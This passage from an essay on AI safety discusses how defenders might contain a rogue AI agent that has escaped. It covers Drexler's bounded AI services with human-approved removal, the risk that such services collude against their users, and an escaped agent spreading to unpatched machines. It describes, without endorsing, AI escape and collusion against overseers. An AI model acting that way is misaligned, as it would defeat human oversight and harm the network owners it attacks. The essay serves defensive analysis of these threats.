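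In both papers, the outlook for defenders is worst once an agent has spread worldwide. Gruetzemacher identifies an earlier period, when a capable agent has just escaped and still depends on a few machines that defenders can identify. If defenders noticed the agent during that period, they could use the cheap and selective measures at the top of the table.

### Drexler's defensive services

An AI powerful enough to defeat a rogue agent may be too independent to trust. The engineer K. Eric Drexler offers a possible way around this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded job, such as checking a program for flaws, with limited time and computing power. Together they could be as capable as any single agent, though none would pursue long-term goals of its own.

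Defenders could divide the hunter's work in the same way. One service could look for unusual activity, another compare suspicious programs with known copies of the agent, and a third propose how to remove it. A person or a separate system would approve the removal. No part would need to move freely across networks and act without approval. But each handover would take time, and an agent that made all its own decisions might move faster.

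Drexler argues that people could have very capable AI services before anyone builds a very capable independent agent, and could use them to secure software, watch networks and strengthen physical defences. An agent that arrived later would face defences that AI systems at least as capable as itself had spent years preparing, so it could be highly intelligent and hostile and still be unable to take over. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption requires the defenders' AI to keep pace with an unaligned rival, whereas Drexler's defenders would start well ahead.

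Drexler's argument depends on defenders preparing before the agents arrive, and so far events have not followed that order closely. Companies have sold agents widely while many networks still have many known flaws. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents arrived before defenders had prepared. Drexler could fairly answer that those agents were far from able to take over the world, so there is still time to prepare for ones that might be able to. That answer gets weaker as agents improve, unless defences improve faster.

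The argument also depends on the services not conspiring against their users. Drexler thinks developers can prevent collusion by giving services different training, separate tasks and little knowledge of one another. Companies that use the same model to do the work and check it have given up much of that protection.

Coordination may be the hardest requirement to meet. AI services could find a flaw and write a patch, but someone still has to install it. The Conficker worm infected millions of machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched before the worm appeared. Services that installed patches automatically would help, if owners allowed them to and governments trusted software written in other countries. Otherwise, the best-defended companies would become very hard to attack, and an agent would look for machines whose owners hadn't installed the patches.
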